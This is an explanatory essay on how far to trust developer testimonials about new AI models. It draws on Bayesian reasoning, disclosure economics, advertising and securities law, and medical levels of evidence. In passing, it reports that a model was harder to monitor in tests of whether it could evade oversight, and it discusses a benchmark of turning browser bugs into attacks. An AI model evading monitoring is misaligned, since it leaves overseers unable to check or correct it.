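# How much weight developer testimonials about new AI model capabilities should get

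## What is a developer testimonial, and what does it claim?

When a company releases a new AI model, much of the first news about its abilities comes from staff, business partners or early testers who had access before the public did. A developer testimonial is a report from one of these people about what the model did or how good it is, made without a fixed procedure that others could repeat. "Developer" here means a company that builds AI models, such as Anthropic, OpenAI or Google, not a person who writes software. Test scores usually come out on the same day, often on the same web page, so readers have to decide how much the testimonials should change their view of the model once they have seen the scores.

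Anthropic launched its model Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026 with a typical developer testimonial. The payments company Stripe, which had tested the model early, reported that Fable 5 had "compressed months of engineering into days." The announcement, *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5*, gives the example of a migration (a change applied throughout the code) in a 50-million-line Ruby codebase. It says Fable 5 finished in a day what would have taken a whole team more than two months by hand.

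Part of this checks out. Stripe's engineering blog describes a Ruby codebase of about 50 million lines with roughly 100,000 test files, so the setting is real and the company had the means to notice if the migration broke something. But Anthropic did not say what the migration was, how many attempts it took, how much programmers had to repair afterwards, or who produced the two-month estimate for work that no team did. The most important omission is what the migration was, because even a very large change can be mechanical. Stripe's *Formatting an entire 25 million line codebase overnight* describes how two programmers reformatted 25 million lines with rubyfmt, an ordinary formatting tool. That too would have taken a team months by hand, and nobody would call it a sign of intelligence. Fable 5's migration should be compared with a script if it was equally mechanical, but it was a large feat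 if every change called for judgment. So a reader has decent grounds to believe that Fable 5 completed a big migration at Stripe, but very little idea how hard it was.

### Who gives testimonials

Staff often post their own impressions. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz's *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* reproduces a June 2026 post by Boris Cherny, who created Claude Code, Anthropic's tool for programmers. Cherny called Fable 5 the biggest step up he had "felt in our models" since the previous November. He also reported that when he asked Fable 5 to fix a bug, it took measurements, added logs and confirmed that the fix worked before reporting success. Unlike his overall impression, that behavior is something other users can look for themselves.

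Developers also retell their employees' stories under the company's name. OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Astra*, a product page from September 2026, describes how the company's engineers used the new model to find a memory bottleneck in a test environment. The fix cut the delay per turn by a factor of 25 but raised peak memory use by roughly 30%, and including that drawback makes the story more useful than most.

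Executives tend to speak more broadly. At a press briefing on 3 September 2026, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said he personally believed the company had reached artificial general intelligence, or AGI, and ended with "Welcome to the AGI era." According to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026), he left users to decide whether Astra meets the definition. No test can confirm or refute such a statement until someone specifies what would count as AGI. But OpenAI also acknowledged that day that Astra was harder to monitor in tests of whether it could evade oversight, and called the decline serious.

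Customers also give testimonials. Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Releases Claude Fable 5 along with Providing Mythos 5* quotes Mario Rodriguez, chief product officer at GitHub, who credited Fable 5 with "a level of autonomy and reliability that exceeds previous benchmarks." Rodriguez named no benchmark and gave no figure. Silas Alberti, who leads research at the coding company Cognition, appeared in publicity for two rivals within about two months. According to Anthropic's *Working at the frontier* (2026), posted on 10 July, Fable 5 is the first Claude model that Alberti would trust to run overnight. On OpenAI's September page, Alberti credits Astra with state-of-the-art results on one of Cognition's internal benchmarks. Both statements may well be sincere, since models improve over a summer and Cognition uses models from both companies in its product, Devin.

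Developer testimonials can involve a conflict of interest, meaning a stake, financial or other, that could sway what a person reports. An employee plainly has one, while a customer's is harder to identify. Anthropic's *Working at the frontier* calls the coding company Cursor "an unusually neutral judge" because it supports every major model. That is a fair reason to expect little bias between developers, but Cursor may not be neutral about whether AI models in general write good code, since it sells AI coding tools and has its own models. Anthropic also picks which customers to quote, and introduced its Fable 5 quotations as "a selection." Mowshowitz calls such launch quotations "a bit of a running joke," but found the Fable 5 set more convincing than usual.

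Early testers who publish reviews have more room, and the good ones use it to disclose their position. The newsletter Latent Space said in its launch-day review of Astra that it had early access and had used more than 20 billion tokens, the fragments of text that models read and write. It called Astra one of a new class of fully capable "AI Engineers." Reviews can also be mixed. Katie Parrott, writing for Every, liked Astra's writing and design work but reported that the rival Fable 5.1 still did better on complicated apps and that the reviewers would keep using it.

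Finally, staff surveys appear in system cards, the documents in which developers report their tests of a model at release. Anthropic's April 2026 card for Claude Mythos Preview includes a survey of 18 employees, one of whom thought the model could already replace an entry-level research scientist or engineer. Such surveys sit among hundreds of pages of formal tests, which makes them seem more formal. Even the formal tests are mostly the developer's own work. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, dated 1 September, states that the company ran most of the evaluations in-house.

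### Five claims, and what would settle them

The alternative to a testimonial is a structured evaluation, in which evaluators set the tasks, procedure and scoring in advance and apply them to every case. The most common form is the benchmark, which compares models using a fixed set of tasks and a scoring rule. The evidence a reader should ask for depends on what the developer claims, and people who praise a model often start with one claim and move to a bigger one.

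The most modest claim is that a model did something once. The best evidence for this is the output itself, if others can examine it. In *Initial impressions of Claude Fable 5*, the programmer Simon Willison (2026) describes spending about five and a half hours with the model on launch day, having had no early access. Willison asked for a new feature in one piece of software. Fable 5 built it, then reworked an underlying library to support it, and Willison published the library as a numbered release "almost entirely written by Fable." Anyone can install it and read the code. But the code doesn't show how much of the thinking came from the person using the model, so judging that also requires a record of the work. In the first weeks of using Mythos Preview, Anthropic's staff made several claims that the model had independently delivered a major research contribution. When the company followed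 up, it found that the contributions were real but smaller than claimed or different in kind, and that in some cases the model had reliably carried out a plan specified by a human.

A claim of reliability, like GitHub's, needs a success rate that counts failures and a description of the tasks. The description can matter as much as the rate. Anthropic reported that Mythos Preview turned bugs in the Firefox browser into working attacks 72% of the time, compared with 1% for an earlier model. *Against Credulous AI Hype*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, points out that the test environment lacked some of Firefox's critical defenses, and that nearly all the successes relied on the same two bugs, which Firefox's makers had since fixed. With those two bugs removed, Mythos Preview fully succeeded 4.4% of the time. Both figures are accurate, but a reader who hears only the first will badly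 misjudge how often the model would succeed against a browser without those bugs.

To show that one model beats another, a tester has to give both the same tasks under the same conditions. In the comparison table on Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* page, Fable 5.2 scores 49.1% on FrontierCode 2.0, a coding benchmark, and GPT-6 Astra scores 42.8%. On AutomationBench, which covers business workflows, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon leads with 53.9%, and Fable 5.2 scores 51.4%. The scores for one cybersecurity benchmark are much less comparable than they seem because, according to a footnote, each developer's scores come from different tasks. A claim that a model is "best" is even harder to assess when it doesn't name a task. OpenAI called Astra the world's most intelligent model. Willison (2026) noted on launch day that the testing company Artificial Analysis gave Astra 61 on its Intelligence Index,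 level with OpenAI's previous model and five points below Claude Fable 5.1. Yet Latent Space listed Astra's near-perfect scores on very hard tests of mathematics and puzzle-solving, and counted many metrics on which it beat Fable 5.1.

Claims about saved time are harder to settle, because they compare what happened with what would have happened otherwise. The usual remedy is a randomized trial, which here could mean tossing a coin for each programming task to decide whether the programmer may use AI, so that the two groups of tasks are alike, then comparing the times. Neither Stripe's figure of two months nor Willison's remark that several hours with Fable 5 felt like "several days' worth of work" came from such a comparison. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, published a survey in May in which respondents estimated that AI had multiplied the value of their work by 1.3 in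 March 2025 and by 2 in March 2026. METR's own staff gave the lowest estimates of any group. METR suspects they had in mind earlier findings that people perceive a larger benefit than the one measured.

Even a careful survey can leave it unclear what its number measures. In the Mythos Preview system card, Anthropic's technical staff put their uplift, the gain in productivity from working with the model rather than without AI, at about 4 times on average. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, a post from an AI safety organization, describes one literal reading, that Anthropic would be as well off without AI if every technical employee did four hours of work in each hour. A person could also mean only that the tasks they give the model go four times faster, which is a much smaller gain if those tasks fill a fraction of the week. Anthropic estimated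 that the reported uplift would speed up its overall research progress by a factor of less than 2, partly because research also depends on computing power.

The boldest claim is that progress as a whole has sped up. Supporting it takes repeated measurements on one scale. In the same card, Anthropic combined hundreds of benchmarks into a single score for each model and plotted its best models' scores over time. It then fitted one straight line to the earlier part and another to the later part, and divided the later slope by the earlier one. A ratio of 2 would mean scores were rising twice as fast as before. Anthropic got ratios from 1.86 to 4.3, depending on where it placed the break between the lines. The ratio doesn't show what caused the speedup. Anthropic attributed it to human research after interviewing the people involved, but admitted that this was the part of its case it could least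 substantiate in public.

### Whether to discount insiders or credit them

In *Can You Trust An AI Press Release?*, a July 2024 essay for the magazine Asterisk, the AI safety researcher Lawrence Chan answered "Of course not." Chan mostly objects to how companies choose their comparisons. OpenAI reported that its model GPT-4o scored 88.7% on a broad academic exam when allowed to reason step by step, but compared this with rivals' scores obtained without such reasoning. Under the same conditions as its rivals, GPT-4o scored 87.2%. Anthropic compared Claude 3 Opus with year-old figures for GPT-4, although a newer version of GPT-4 did better than Opus on more than half of the benchmarks with scores for both.

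Chan is less dismissive than the opening line suggests. Chan says that specific claims about scores are "almost always correct," that large gaps are meaningful, and that misleading comparisons aren't necessarily deliberate. Having used the models, Chan even thought Claude 3 was slightly better than GPT-4, so Anthropic's headline was about right even though the comparison behind it was poor. Developers can also understate an ability, as one of Chan's cases shows. OpenAI tested whether GPT-4 helped people with the steps of making a biological weapon, but treated five parts of one task as five separate tests, and so found no statistically significant effect. Chan argues that the results did show one when taken as a whole.

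*Against Credulous AI Hype* goes further. It argues that readers should treat launch documents as advertising, which doesn't make everything in them false, because each release represents billions of dollars in spending and the hope of billions more in investment. Some of the objections in the replies beneath the post are sound. The post cites an "independent" analysis in which small open models found many of the same vulnerabilities as Mythos. One commenter objects that AISLE, the company behind the analysis, gave its models the relevant pieces of code instead of making them search, and that its business depends on big models mattering less than the software around them, which is a conflict of interest on the skeptical side. Another reply is that warning customers your product may be extremely dangerous is a strange way to sell it, though a further commenter answers that OpenAI marketed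 GPT-2 that way. The post's critics seem to have the stronger case when a false claim would be exposed quickly. Anthropic said it had found serious flaws in major operating systems and browsers, and if that were false, it would come out before long.

*AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) makes the case for believing insiders. In November 2026 METR, which had deep access to Anthropic's internal data, reported that the company's models were improving about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. It also reported that AI's own contribution to research probably explained most of the acceleration. Mowshowitz found it odd that anyone was surprised, since people at the labs "were already shouting from the rooftops." The researcher Ryan Greenblatt, by contrast, had expected a speed-up of only 1.15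 to 1.3 times for the year. Insiders had an advantage here mainly because they could see models that their companies had not released. Someone who could see only the public models could still argue that there had been one jump, at Mythos, and otherwise no change of pace.

This episode is limited evidence for trusting insiders generally, because it is a single case and a favorable one. It also depends on which insiders one listened to. Anthropic's formal documents made much more moderate claims than the most excited statements did. In April it concluded that AI had not doubled the company's pace, and on 1 September it described the newest model's effect on its research as in line with current trends.

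Chan and Mowshowitz disagree less than their tones suggest, because they are mostly judging different claims. Chan writes about comparisons between released models, which outsiders can rerun within weeks. Mowshowitz writes about a trend among models that outsiders can't use, so a reader who ignores insiders has little other evidence. METR's report only partly makes up for this. Anthropic redacted some of the findings that most shaped METR's conclusions about risk, so the public has to trust METR on those points.

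## What makes one person's report stronger evidence than another's?

Praise for a new model is strong evidence only if people would seldom give the same praise to a worse one. Probability theory makes this exact. Let C be a claim, for example that a new model writes much better code than the last, and let R be a report, for example that an early tester praises its code. Bayes' rule gives the probability of the claim after the report:

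P(C | R) = P(R | C) × P(C) / P(R)

P(C) is the probability that the reader gave the claim beforehand, and P(R | C) is the probability of hearing the report if the claim is true. The rule has the same form if the claim is false:

P(not C | R) = P(R | not C) × P(not C) / P(R)

Dividing the first equation by the second cancels P(R), which is the hardest of these quantities to estimate:

P(C | R) / P(not C | R) = (P(C) / P(not C)) × (P(R | C) / P(R | not C))

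The likelihood ratio is the probability of a report if the claim is true divided by its probability if the claim is false. The odds after the report equal the odds before it multiplied by this ratio. A reader who gives the claim a 20% chance has odds of 1 to 4. A report that is three times as probable if the claim is true as if it is false raises the odds to 3 to 4, or a 43% chance. If the report is equally probable either way, the ratio is 1 and the odds don't change.

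The strength of a tester's praise as evidence depends on the ratio between how often they praise good models and how often they praise mediocre ones. Suppose an enthusiastic tester praises 95% of good models and 90% of mediocre ones, while a harsh tester praises 30% of good models and 2% of mediocre ones. The enthusiast's praise has a ratio of about 1.06, so it is almost no evidence that a model is good. The harsh tester's praise has a ratio of 15, enough to move a reader from even odds to 94%, even though this tester fails to praise most good models. The enthusiast's complaints are stronger evidence than the harsh tester's, because a complaint from the enthusiast halves the odds that the model is good, while one from the harsh tester cuts them by less than a third.

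### Five quotations from fifty testers

Developers choose which testers to quote on a launch page. Suppose a developer gives 50 testers a new model and prints five glowing quotations, and that half of all testers love a good model while a tenth love a mediocre one. The developer can fill its page whenever at least five of the 50 love the model. With a good model this is almost certain. A mediocre model would have about five fans on average, and the chance of at least five is 0.57. The likelihood ratio is therefore 1 divided by 0.57, or about 1.8, which moves a reader from even odds to a 64% probability that the model is good.

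Now suppose someone draws five testers at random and all five love the model. The chance of this is 0.5⁵ for a good model and 0.1⁵ for a mediocre one, so this result is 5⁵, or 3,125, times as likely if the model is good. A reader who started at even odds should now be more than 99.9% sure the model is good.

The number of testers behind the five quotations makes most of the difference:

| Testers with access | Chance of at least five fans, good model | Chance of at least five fans, mediocre model | Likelihood ratio |
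|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 3% | 0.001% | 3,125 |
| 10 | 62% | 0.16% | about 380 |
| 20 | 99% | 4.3% | 23 |
| 50 | nearly 100% | 57% | 1.8 |
| 100 | nearly 100% | 98% | 1.02 |

The same quotations would count against the model if a reader learned that the other 45 of the 50 testers did not love it. The ratio would then be 5⁵ × (5/9)⁴⁵, or about 1 to 100 million against the model.

These figures assume that testers make up their minds independently and that the developer didn't choose people who are easily impressed. If it did, and 30% of its testers would love even a mediocre model, then unanimous praise from five of them drawn at random has a ratio of only 13. The calculation also treats every quotation as if it said only "I love it." A quotation that describes something a mediocre model could hardly do is stronger evidence.

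Yudkowsky (2007), in *What Evidence Filtered Evidence?*, uses the example of a coin that lands heads either two thirds or one third of the time. Someone flips it ten times and announces that the fourth, sixth and ninth flips came up heads. If the speaker chose those three flips in advance, the announcement favors the heads-biased coin by 8 to 1. If the speaker always announces every head, the other seven flips were tails, and the same announcement favors the tails-biased coin by 16 to 1. A listener therefore has to consider how the speaker chooses what to report, as well as the three heads.

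Yudkowsky's essay also warns against using selection as an excuse to ignore unwelcome evidence. Someone who already knows the best arguments for their own side can't assume that more favorable evidence is being withheld, so they have to accept a contrary fact. A skeptic who knows the usual failures of coding models should therefore still count a real success, even if a marketing department selected it. In a comment on the essay, the economist Robin Hanson asked which filters people typically apply in each area of life. For a model launch, it helps to know how many people had access, who chose the quotations, and whether testers were free to publish complaints.

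### What silence reveals

A reader could also assume the worst about anything a developer leaves out. In *Good News and Bad News*, the economist Milgrom (1981) studied a sale in which buyers do this. The seller has several pieces of data about a product and can hide any of them, but can't falsify them. Milgrom proved that the seller ends up revealing everything that matters to the buyer.

An example with ten sellers, whose products each have a different score from 1 to 10, shows why. If buyers assumed a silent seller's product was average, at 5.5, every seller with a 6 or better would publish their score. The remaining sellers' products would average 3, so those with a 4 or a 5 would publish too. This continues until only the seller with the worst product has no reason to publish.

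The proof depends on buyers being able to tell that the seller has withheld something. For well-known benchmarks they often can. Programmers know that FrontierCode exists and that any large developer could run it, so a missing score would look suspicious. This may be one reason why Anthropic's table for Fable 5.2 includes AutomationBench, on which Google's model came first. But nobody outside the company knows how many early testers had nothing good to say, so readers can't tell that those testers' opinions are missing. Economists have since studied sellers who may truly have no data, and found that sellers with bad results can then withhold them, because buyers can't distinguish them from sellers with no results. A developer that leaves out a new or expensive benchmark can likewise pass for one that never ran it.

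Milgrom also considered a buyer who has time for only a few of the seller's facts. The seller then shows the most favorable ones, and the buyer assumes that none of the others is better than the weakest one shown. This is much closer to a page of customer quotations, and it suggests reading the least enthusiastic quotation first, since the unpublished ones were probably no better. The inference is loose because companies also pick quotations from customers who are well known. A company may have published a bland sentence from GitHub instead of an enthusiastic one from a little-known firm.

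### When talk is free

Milgrom's seller can hide things but can't lie. Crawford and Sobel (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, studied what economists call cheap talk, where the better-informed side can say anything without penalty and the listener can't check it. They found that cheap talk can still carry information, but the speaker reveals only a range that contains the truth, never the exact value.

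Suppose that a model's quality is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 100, that the developer wants the public's estimate to be 10 points above the truth, and that both sides measure their loss by the square of the distance from the estimate they want. The developer can then convey at most two messages, "weak" for anything below 30 and "strong" for anything above. The public will estimate 15 if it hears "weak" and 65 if it hears "strong." A developer whose model is exactly at 30 wants an estimate of 40, which is 25 points from both, so it has no reason to prefer either word. A finer scale would not work, because developers just below each boundary would claim the higher grade. If the developer wants an estimate 25 or more points too high, its statements convey no information.

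This explains a good deal about launch language. OpenAI's description of GPT-6 Astra as the world's most intelligent model may mean little more than "strong." A company that wanted the highest possible estimate regardless of the truth would be worse off than the one in the example, because any phrase that impressed people would appear at every launch and stop impressing them.

According to lecture slides from MIT OpenCourseWare, cheap talk can reveal everything the speaker knows when both sides want the same outcome, and is worthless when one side's gain is the other's loss. Developers usually fall between these extremes, because customers who feel misled can leave. A company's advice about which of its own models suits a task is therefore easier to believe than its comparison with a rival's model, at least when its own models are similarly profitable.

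Kartik's *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* treats Milgrom's honest seller and the speaker who can lie without penalty as two ends of a continuum. Launch claims fall at different points along it. Publishing a false score on a public benchmark is risky, because outsiders can rerun the test and embarrass the company. Boris Cherny's remark that Fable 5 felt like the biggest step up since November would carry almost no risk if it were false, because nobody else can check a feeling. Cherny may well have meant it, but a reader has to rely much more on his character and past judgment.

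### How an outsider can choose between experts

The philosopher Alvin Goldman (2001), in *Experts: Which Ones Should You Trust?*, asked how people who can't judge a subject themselves should choose between experts who disagree. He suggested looking at the arguments on each side, how many other experts agree, what qualified third parties think of the experts, each expert's interests and biases, and how often each has been right before.

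A novice often can't tell whether an expert's argument is correct, but can notice whether the other side has an answer to it. In the dispute over Mythos Preview, a reader who knows nothing about security can see why it matters that AISLE gave its small models the relevant code, and can look for a rebuttal. Goldman recognized a weakness in this method, which is that some people are simply good at debating.

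The number of people who agree can be misleading when their opinions aren't independent. Goldman describes a guru whose followers believe whatever the guru believes. A follower would agree whether the guru was right or wrong, so the follower's agreement has a likelihood ratio of 1 and adds no evidence. Twenty employees who praise a model on launch day aren't that deferential, but they have often seen the same internal demonstrations and read the same messages from colleagues, so their posts should count for much less than 20 independent opinions.

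A third party's opinion is useful if they have seen the evidence. A degree in computer science doesn't show that someone can judge a new model, so credentials help less here than in medicine. METR's review of Anthropic is better evidence than an opinion backed only by credentials, because METR saw the company's internal data. Novices can spot conflicts of interest more easily than technical errors. Research on sponsored drug trials shows that these conflicts matter even when nobody lies. Agreement among people on one side is also weaker evidence when they all hold shares in the same company.

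Goldman thought past success might be the novice's best guide. Most people can't judge an astronomer's calculation of the next eclipse, but they can look at the sky on the day. Similarly, a reader who can't evaluate an insider's prediction in June can often see by December whether it came true. Judging a track record takes some record-keeping, since people remember the predictions that were spectacularly right or wrong and forget the rest.

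### Statements against the speaker's interest

An admission that hurts the speaker is strong evidence, because few people would make it up. For the same reason, Rule 804(b)(3) of the US Federal Rules of Evidence lets a court admit an unavailable witness's out-of-court statement if it was so contrary to the witness's own interest that a reasonable person would have made it only if they believed it.

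Elon Musk, whose company SpaceX develops the Grok models, made what looks like such an admission on 10 November 2026. IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Admits Grok 4.8 Is 'Not as Good' as Anthropic Rival* (2026) reports that he said his unreleased Grok 4.8 was "not as good" as Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, which he called a masterpiece. Suppose an executive in Musk's position would admit to being behind 20% of the time when it was true and 1% of the time when it was false. The admission then has a likelihood ratio of 20. If the same executive would claim to be ahead 90% of the time when it was true and 60% of the time when it was false, that claim has a ratio of 1.5. These percentages are guesses, but any plausible ones leave a large gap between the two ratios.

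When SpaceX released Grok 4.5 in July, Musk called it "an Opus-class model, but faster, more token-efficient and lower cost," according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). That may have been true, and a chart released with the model showed it beating Opus 4.8 on several benchmarks. But Musk would have had reason to write something similar about almost any new Grok, so the chart is better evidence than his description.

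The November remark may have been less against Musk's interest than it seems, because his company gains from Anthropic's success. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic is SpaceX's biggest customer, bringing in a third of revenue*, relays a Bloomberg report that Anthropic supplied 34.5% of SpaceX's revenue in the third quarter by renting computing power from it. The contracts could bring in up to $120.5 billion through 2029, but Anthropic can cancel after early 2027, so SpaceX has a strong reason to stay on good terms with it. SpaceX also uses Opus 5.5 in its own Grok Bot app, so praise for Opus is now partly praise for Grok Bot. Miranda (2026) reports in *Elon Musk dobla las manos* that Musk announced in October that the app would send tasks to whichever model was best for them, including Opus 5.5.

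Musk's change of tone fits this explanation, but it also fits another. In September 2025 he said that winning "was never in the set of possible outcomes for Anthropic." By July 2026 he was calling Anthropic the leader in AI and admitting he had been "clearly wrong," according to *'I was clearly wrong'* (2026), a news report reposted by ChinaTechNews. In between, Anthropic signed its deal with SpaceX, but it also released Mythos 5 and Fable 5, which Musk gave as his reason.

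Musk may also have wanted to lower expectations for Grok 4.8 so that people would be pleased when it came out, or to make his next boast more believable. But none of these motives gives him much reason to call Grok 4.8 worse if he thought it was better. He could have flattered Anthropic by praising Opus without mentioning Grok. The remark is still good evidence of what he believed.

Musk's admission went against his own interest, which shows that he was sincere but not that he was right. The phrase "not as good" doesn't specify a task, and the model wasn't finished. EconoTimes' *Musk Says Grok 4.8 Enters Reinforcement Learning Before Limited Rollout* (2026) reports that, on the day of the remark, Musk said Grok 4.8 had just entered reinforcement learning, a later stage of training that can change a model's abilities considerably. Outsiders couldn't yet check his claim because there were still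 no official benchmark results as of 6 December (Schock, 2026, *Grok 4.8*).

Musk paired the admission with a prediction that Grok 5 could overtake Opus 5.5 within months. That prediction serves his interest, and Goldman's advice about past success helps in judging it. In August, Axios' *Musk and Zuck make AI comebacks* (2026) reported his forecast that Grok 4.7 would "exceed all current models." A month later, Musk put Grok 4.7 roughly level with Opus 5.0 and said that Grok 4.9 might reach the class of Astra or Fable, according to *马斯克放话* (2026) from the Chinese technology site IT之家. Fable 5 had been out since June, so by his own account the August forecast had failed. One failure is a small sample, but it is a reason to give his view of the current model more weight than his hopes for the next one.

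### When a false statement breaks the law

Laws against deception can deter people from making false claims they would otherwise gain from. In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission's Endorsement Guides explain how the commission applies the general ban on deceptive advertising to testimonials. An endorsement must reflect the endorser's honest opinion or experience, and a company can't use an endorser to make a claim that it couldn't lawfully make itself. Endorsers must also disclose any connection to the company that the audience wouldn't expect and that could affect how much people trust them. In 2023, the commission added early access to a product to its examples of such connections. Latent Space followed this guidance by disclosing its early access to Astra.

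Under the guides, the commission also presumes that people will take a customer's result in an advertisement as typical. A company without evidence that the result is typical should state what customers can generally expect. Applied to Stripe's "months of engineering into days," this would require Anthropic to say how much time most customers save. But the guides refer to consumers, so it is less clear how strictly the commission would apply them to a quotation aimed at businesses. A separate 2024 rule allows fines for fake testimonials and for testimonials from a company's own managers that hide the connection.

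All of this can be true even if a developer doesn't quote its disappointed testers. In the 50-tester example, all five quotations could be honest, with every connection disclosed, and the likelihood ratio would still be 1.8.

Investors have stronger protection than customers. Rule 10b-5 of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) forbids false statements of important facts, and omissions that make a true statement misleading, in connection with buying or selling securities. The rule covers social media posts. In 2018 the SEC sued Musk over a post about taking Tesla private, and he and Tesla each paid $20 million to settle. The law is stricter still for the document a company files, as Anthropic has, before it first sells shares to the public. Investors who buy those shares can sue the company over an important false statement in it without proving that the company meant to deceive.

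These laws apply most strongly to specific statements about the present. Courts generally treat vague praise as sales talk that no sensible investor relies on, and listed companies have some protection for forecasts that carry proper warnings. A false benchmark score in a securities filing could be very expensive, while "Welcome to the AGI era" carries little legal risk. That may be part of why Chan found specific claims about scores so reliable.

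Legal penalties don't stop everyone from making false claims. In April 2025 federal prosecutors and the SEC charged Albert Saniger, the founder of the shopping app Nate, with defrauding investors of more than $40 million. Each of the two criminal counts carries up to 20 years in prison. Saniger had told investors that Nate's AI could complete online purchases without human help except in rare cases. According to the prosecutors, the AI completed effectively none of the purchases, and contractors in the Philippines placed the orders by hand. Investors who tried the app would have seen their orders go through, but they couldn't have told whether a person or the AI had placed them.

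## Where do single cases rank as evidence, and when is one enough?

A launch-day testimonial resembles what doctors call a case report, an account of what happened to one patient, or a few, after a treatment. Medicine has formal rules for how much such reports should count. One of the best known is *The Oxford 2011 Levels of Evidence* from the Oxford Centre for Evidence-Based Medicine, a one-page table that ranks evidence separately for each kind of question. For whether a treatment helps, it has five levels, and each has a rough counterpart for the claim that an AI model speeds up programmers:

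| Level | Evidence that a treatment helps | Counterpart for programmers using AI |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Review of the randomized trials, or randomized trials within single patients | Review of several randomized trials |
| 2 | One randomized trial, or an observational study with a dramatic effect | One randomized trial |
| 3 | Comparison of treated and untreated patients without randomization | Comparison of teams that chose to use AI with teams that didn't |
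| 4 | Series of cases, or comparison with past patients | Customers' accounts, or a team's speed before and after |
| 5 | Reasoning from how the treatment works | Argument that a model that writes code quickly must save time |

Customer quotations rank at level 4 at best, but the ranking of evidence depends on the question. The best evidence of how common a condition is comes from a survey of a random sample, and a trial would be no use. Whether a model is reliable is also a question about frequency, so a claim of reliability needs a representative sample of tasks.

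The levels are starting points. A reader can move a study down if its quality was poor or its patients were unlike the ones in question, and up if the effect was large. *The 2011 Oxford CEBM Evidence Levels of Evidence (Introductory Document)* (Howick, Chalmers and colleagues, 2011) explains that people can use the table even when no systematic review exists, and that the table deliberately does not recommend treatments.

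The other main system, GRADE, rates all the evidence on one outcome together. Schünemann and Higgins, in the handbook of the medical review organization Cochrane, list its four grades of certainty: high, moderate, low and very low. Randomized trials start at high, and observational studies start at low, according to the Australian research council NHMRC's *Assessing certainty of evidence*. Reviewers then lower the grade for any of five reasons, and a page of launch quotations could lose marks on every one:

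- **Risk of bias:** the customers may have a stake in the model's success.
- **Inconsistency:** other early testers may disagree.
- **Indirectness:** Stripe's codebase is unlike most people's.
- **Imprecision:** there are only a few cases.
- **Publication bias:** the developer doesn't print the disappointed testers.

Reviewers can also raise the grade of observational evidence if the effect is very large, if it grows with the dose, or if the likely biases worked against the result. The last reason is why Musk's admission about Grok 4.8 was stronger evidence than a boast would have been. GRADEpro's *GRADE Handbook* allows a one-step increase for an effect that at least doubles or halves a risk, and a two-step increase for a fivefold effect.

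Case reports are usually rated "very low" because they have no control group. If a patient recovers after taking a drug, the report can't show whether the patient would have recovered without it. Case reports also don't include the total number of people who took the drug, so nobody can calculate a rate from them. And doctors are more likely to write up surprising cases.

Even a large number of reports can settle little. *New Adverse Drug Reaction Signals from 2017 to 2021* (Loke, Mattishent and Navaneetharaja, 2024) followed up 56 suspected new side effects of 24 drugs, which researchers had flagged by searching databases of voluntary reports. It found no later study that confirmed any of them, and one that found no link. The databases record how many people reported a problem but not how many took the drug. They also let a researcher run hundreds of comparisons quickly and publish only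 the striking ones. Developers' launch pages similarly leave out how many people tried the model, and developers can publish only the most striking testimonials.

### Objections to ranking by method

Several philosophers have argued against ranking evidence by the type of study. John Worrall's *What Evidence in Evidence-Based Medicine?* (2002) argues that randomization doesn't deserve its special status, because so many things might affect a patient's recovery that some of them will almost certainly differ between the groups in any one trial. Defenders of trials reply that the groups don't have to match perfectly, because the usual statistics already account for chance differences. Those statistics can't account for a doctor who gives the new treatment to the patients most likely to recover. A programmer who uses the new model only for tasks it is good at creates the same problem.

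Nancy Cartwright's *Are RCTs the Gold Standard?* (2007) argues that a good trial shows that a treatment worked in the people who took part, but that expecting it to work elsewhere requires knowing something about why it worked. This limit matters for AI because a trial with one model and one group of programmers may be a poor guide to the next model. It isn't a reason to rank case reports higher, since they have the same limit and cover fewer patients.

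In *The Philosophy of Evidence-Based Medicine* (2011), Jeremy Howick noted that some of the treatments doctors are most confident in have never been tested in a randomized trial. He proposed replacing the fixed ranking with asking whether the effect is larger than all the plausible biases combined could produce. The Oxford levels, which Howick helped write, go some way toward this view by putting an observational study with a dramatic effect on the same level as a randomized trial.

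His question is the most useful of these ideas for judging testimonials. It explains why the rankings usually work, since most effects are small enough that bias could produce the same results, and it shows when to ignore the rankings.

### How often early reports of side effects were right

Case reports have a good record in one area, warning of side effects. *Identification of adverse reactions to new drugs. III* (Venning, 1983) traced how doctors discovered 18 important drug reactions and found that the first alert was almost always an anecdote. That finding doesn't show how many anecdotes were false alarms. *Validity of anecdotal reports of suspected adverse drug reactions* (Venning, 1982) started from the reports instead. It took every apparent first alert that four leading medical journals had published in 1963 and checked what had become of each one 18 years later.

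Of the 47 anecdotal reports, 35 (74%) were clearly correct. But 28 of those had been convincing from the start. In 14, the type of reaction left little doubt about the cause, as when a patient collapsed immediately after an injection. The other 14 had good supporting evidence, for example that the reaction came back when the patient took the drug again (rechallenge), or that the drug's known effects would explain it. The remaining 19 reports were unconvincing when they appeared, and later research verified only seven of them (37%).

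So doctors could learn a lot from a report's details about whether to believe it, and much the same should be true of reports about AI. Rechallenge is also much easier with a model than with a patient, because a tester who got an impressive result can run the same task again in a fresh session. A testimonial that gives the results of ten runs is far better than one that describes only the best of them.

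One of the seven reports that later proved right linked oral contraceptives to heart attacks. A study verified the link seven years later, and controlled studies led to general acceptance after 13 years. Anyone who dismissed the original report as an anecdote would have missed a serious danger. The sensible response to such a report was to investigate it quickly, though it was too weak to justify a ban.

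Usually nobody follows up a case report. *Case reports of suspected adverse drug reactions* (Loke, Price and colleagues, 2006) tracked 63 suspected reactions that five medical journals had reported in 1997. About six years later, 52 of them had received no further detailed evaluation, and controlled studies supported only three. These figures aren't directly comparable with Venning's 74%, because Venning accepted a report if its own details were convincing, while Loke and colleagues looked for later research. A report that nobody has followed up may still be true. Yet the makers of one standard drug reference had added 15 of the suspected reactions to their product information, and only one of those 15 had been confirmed.

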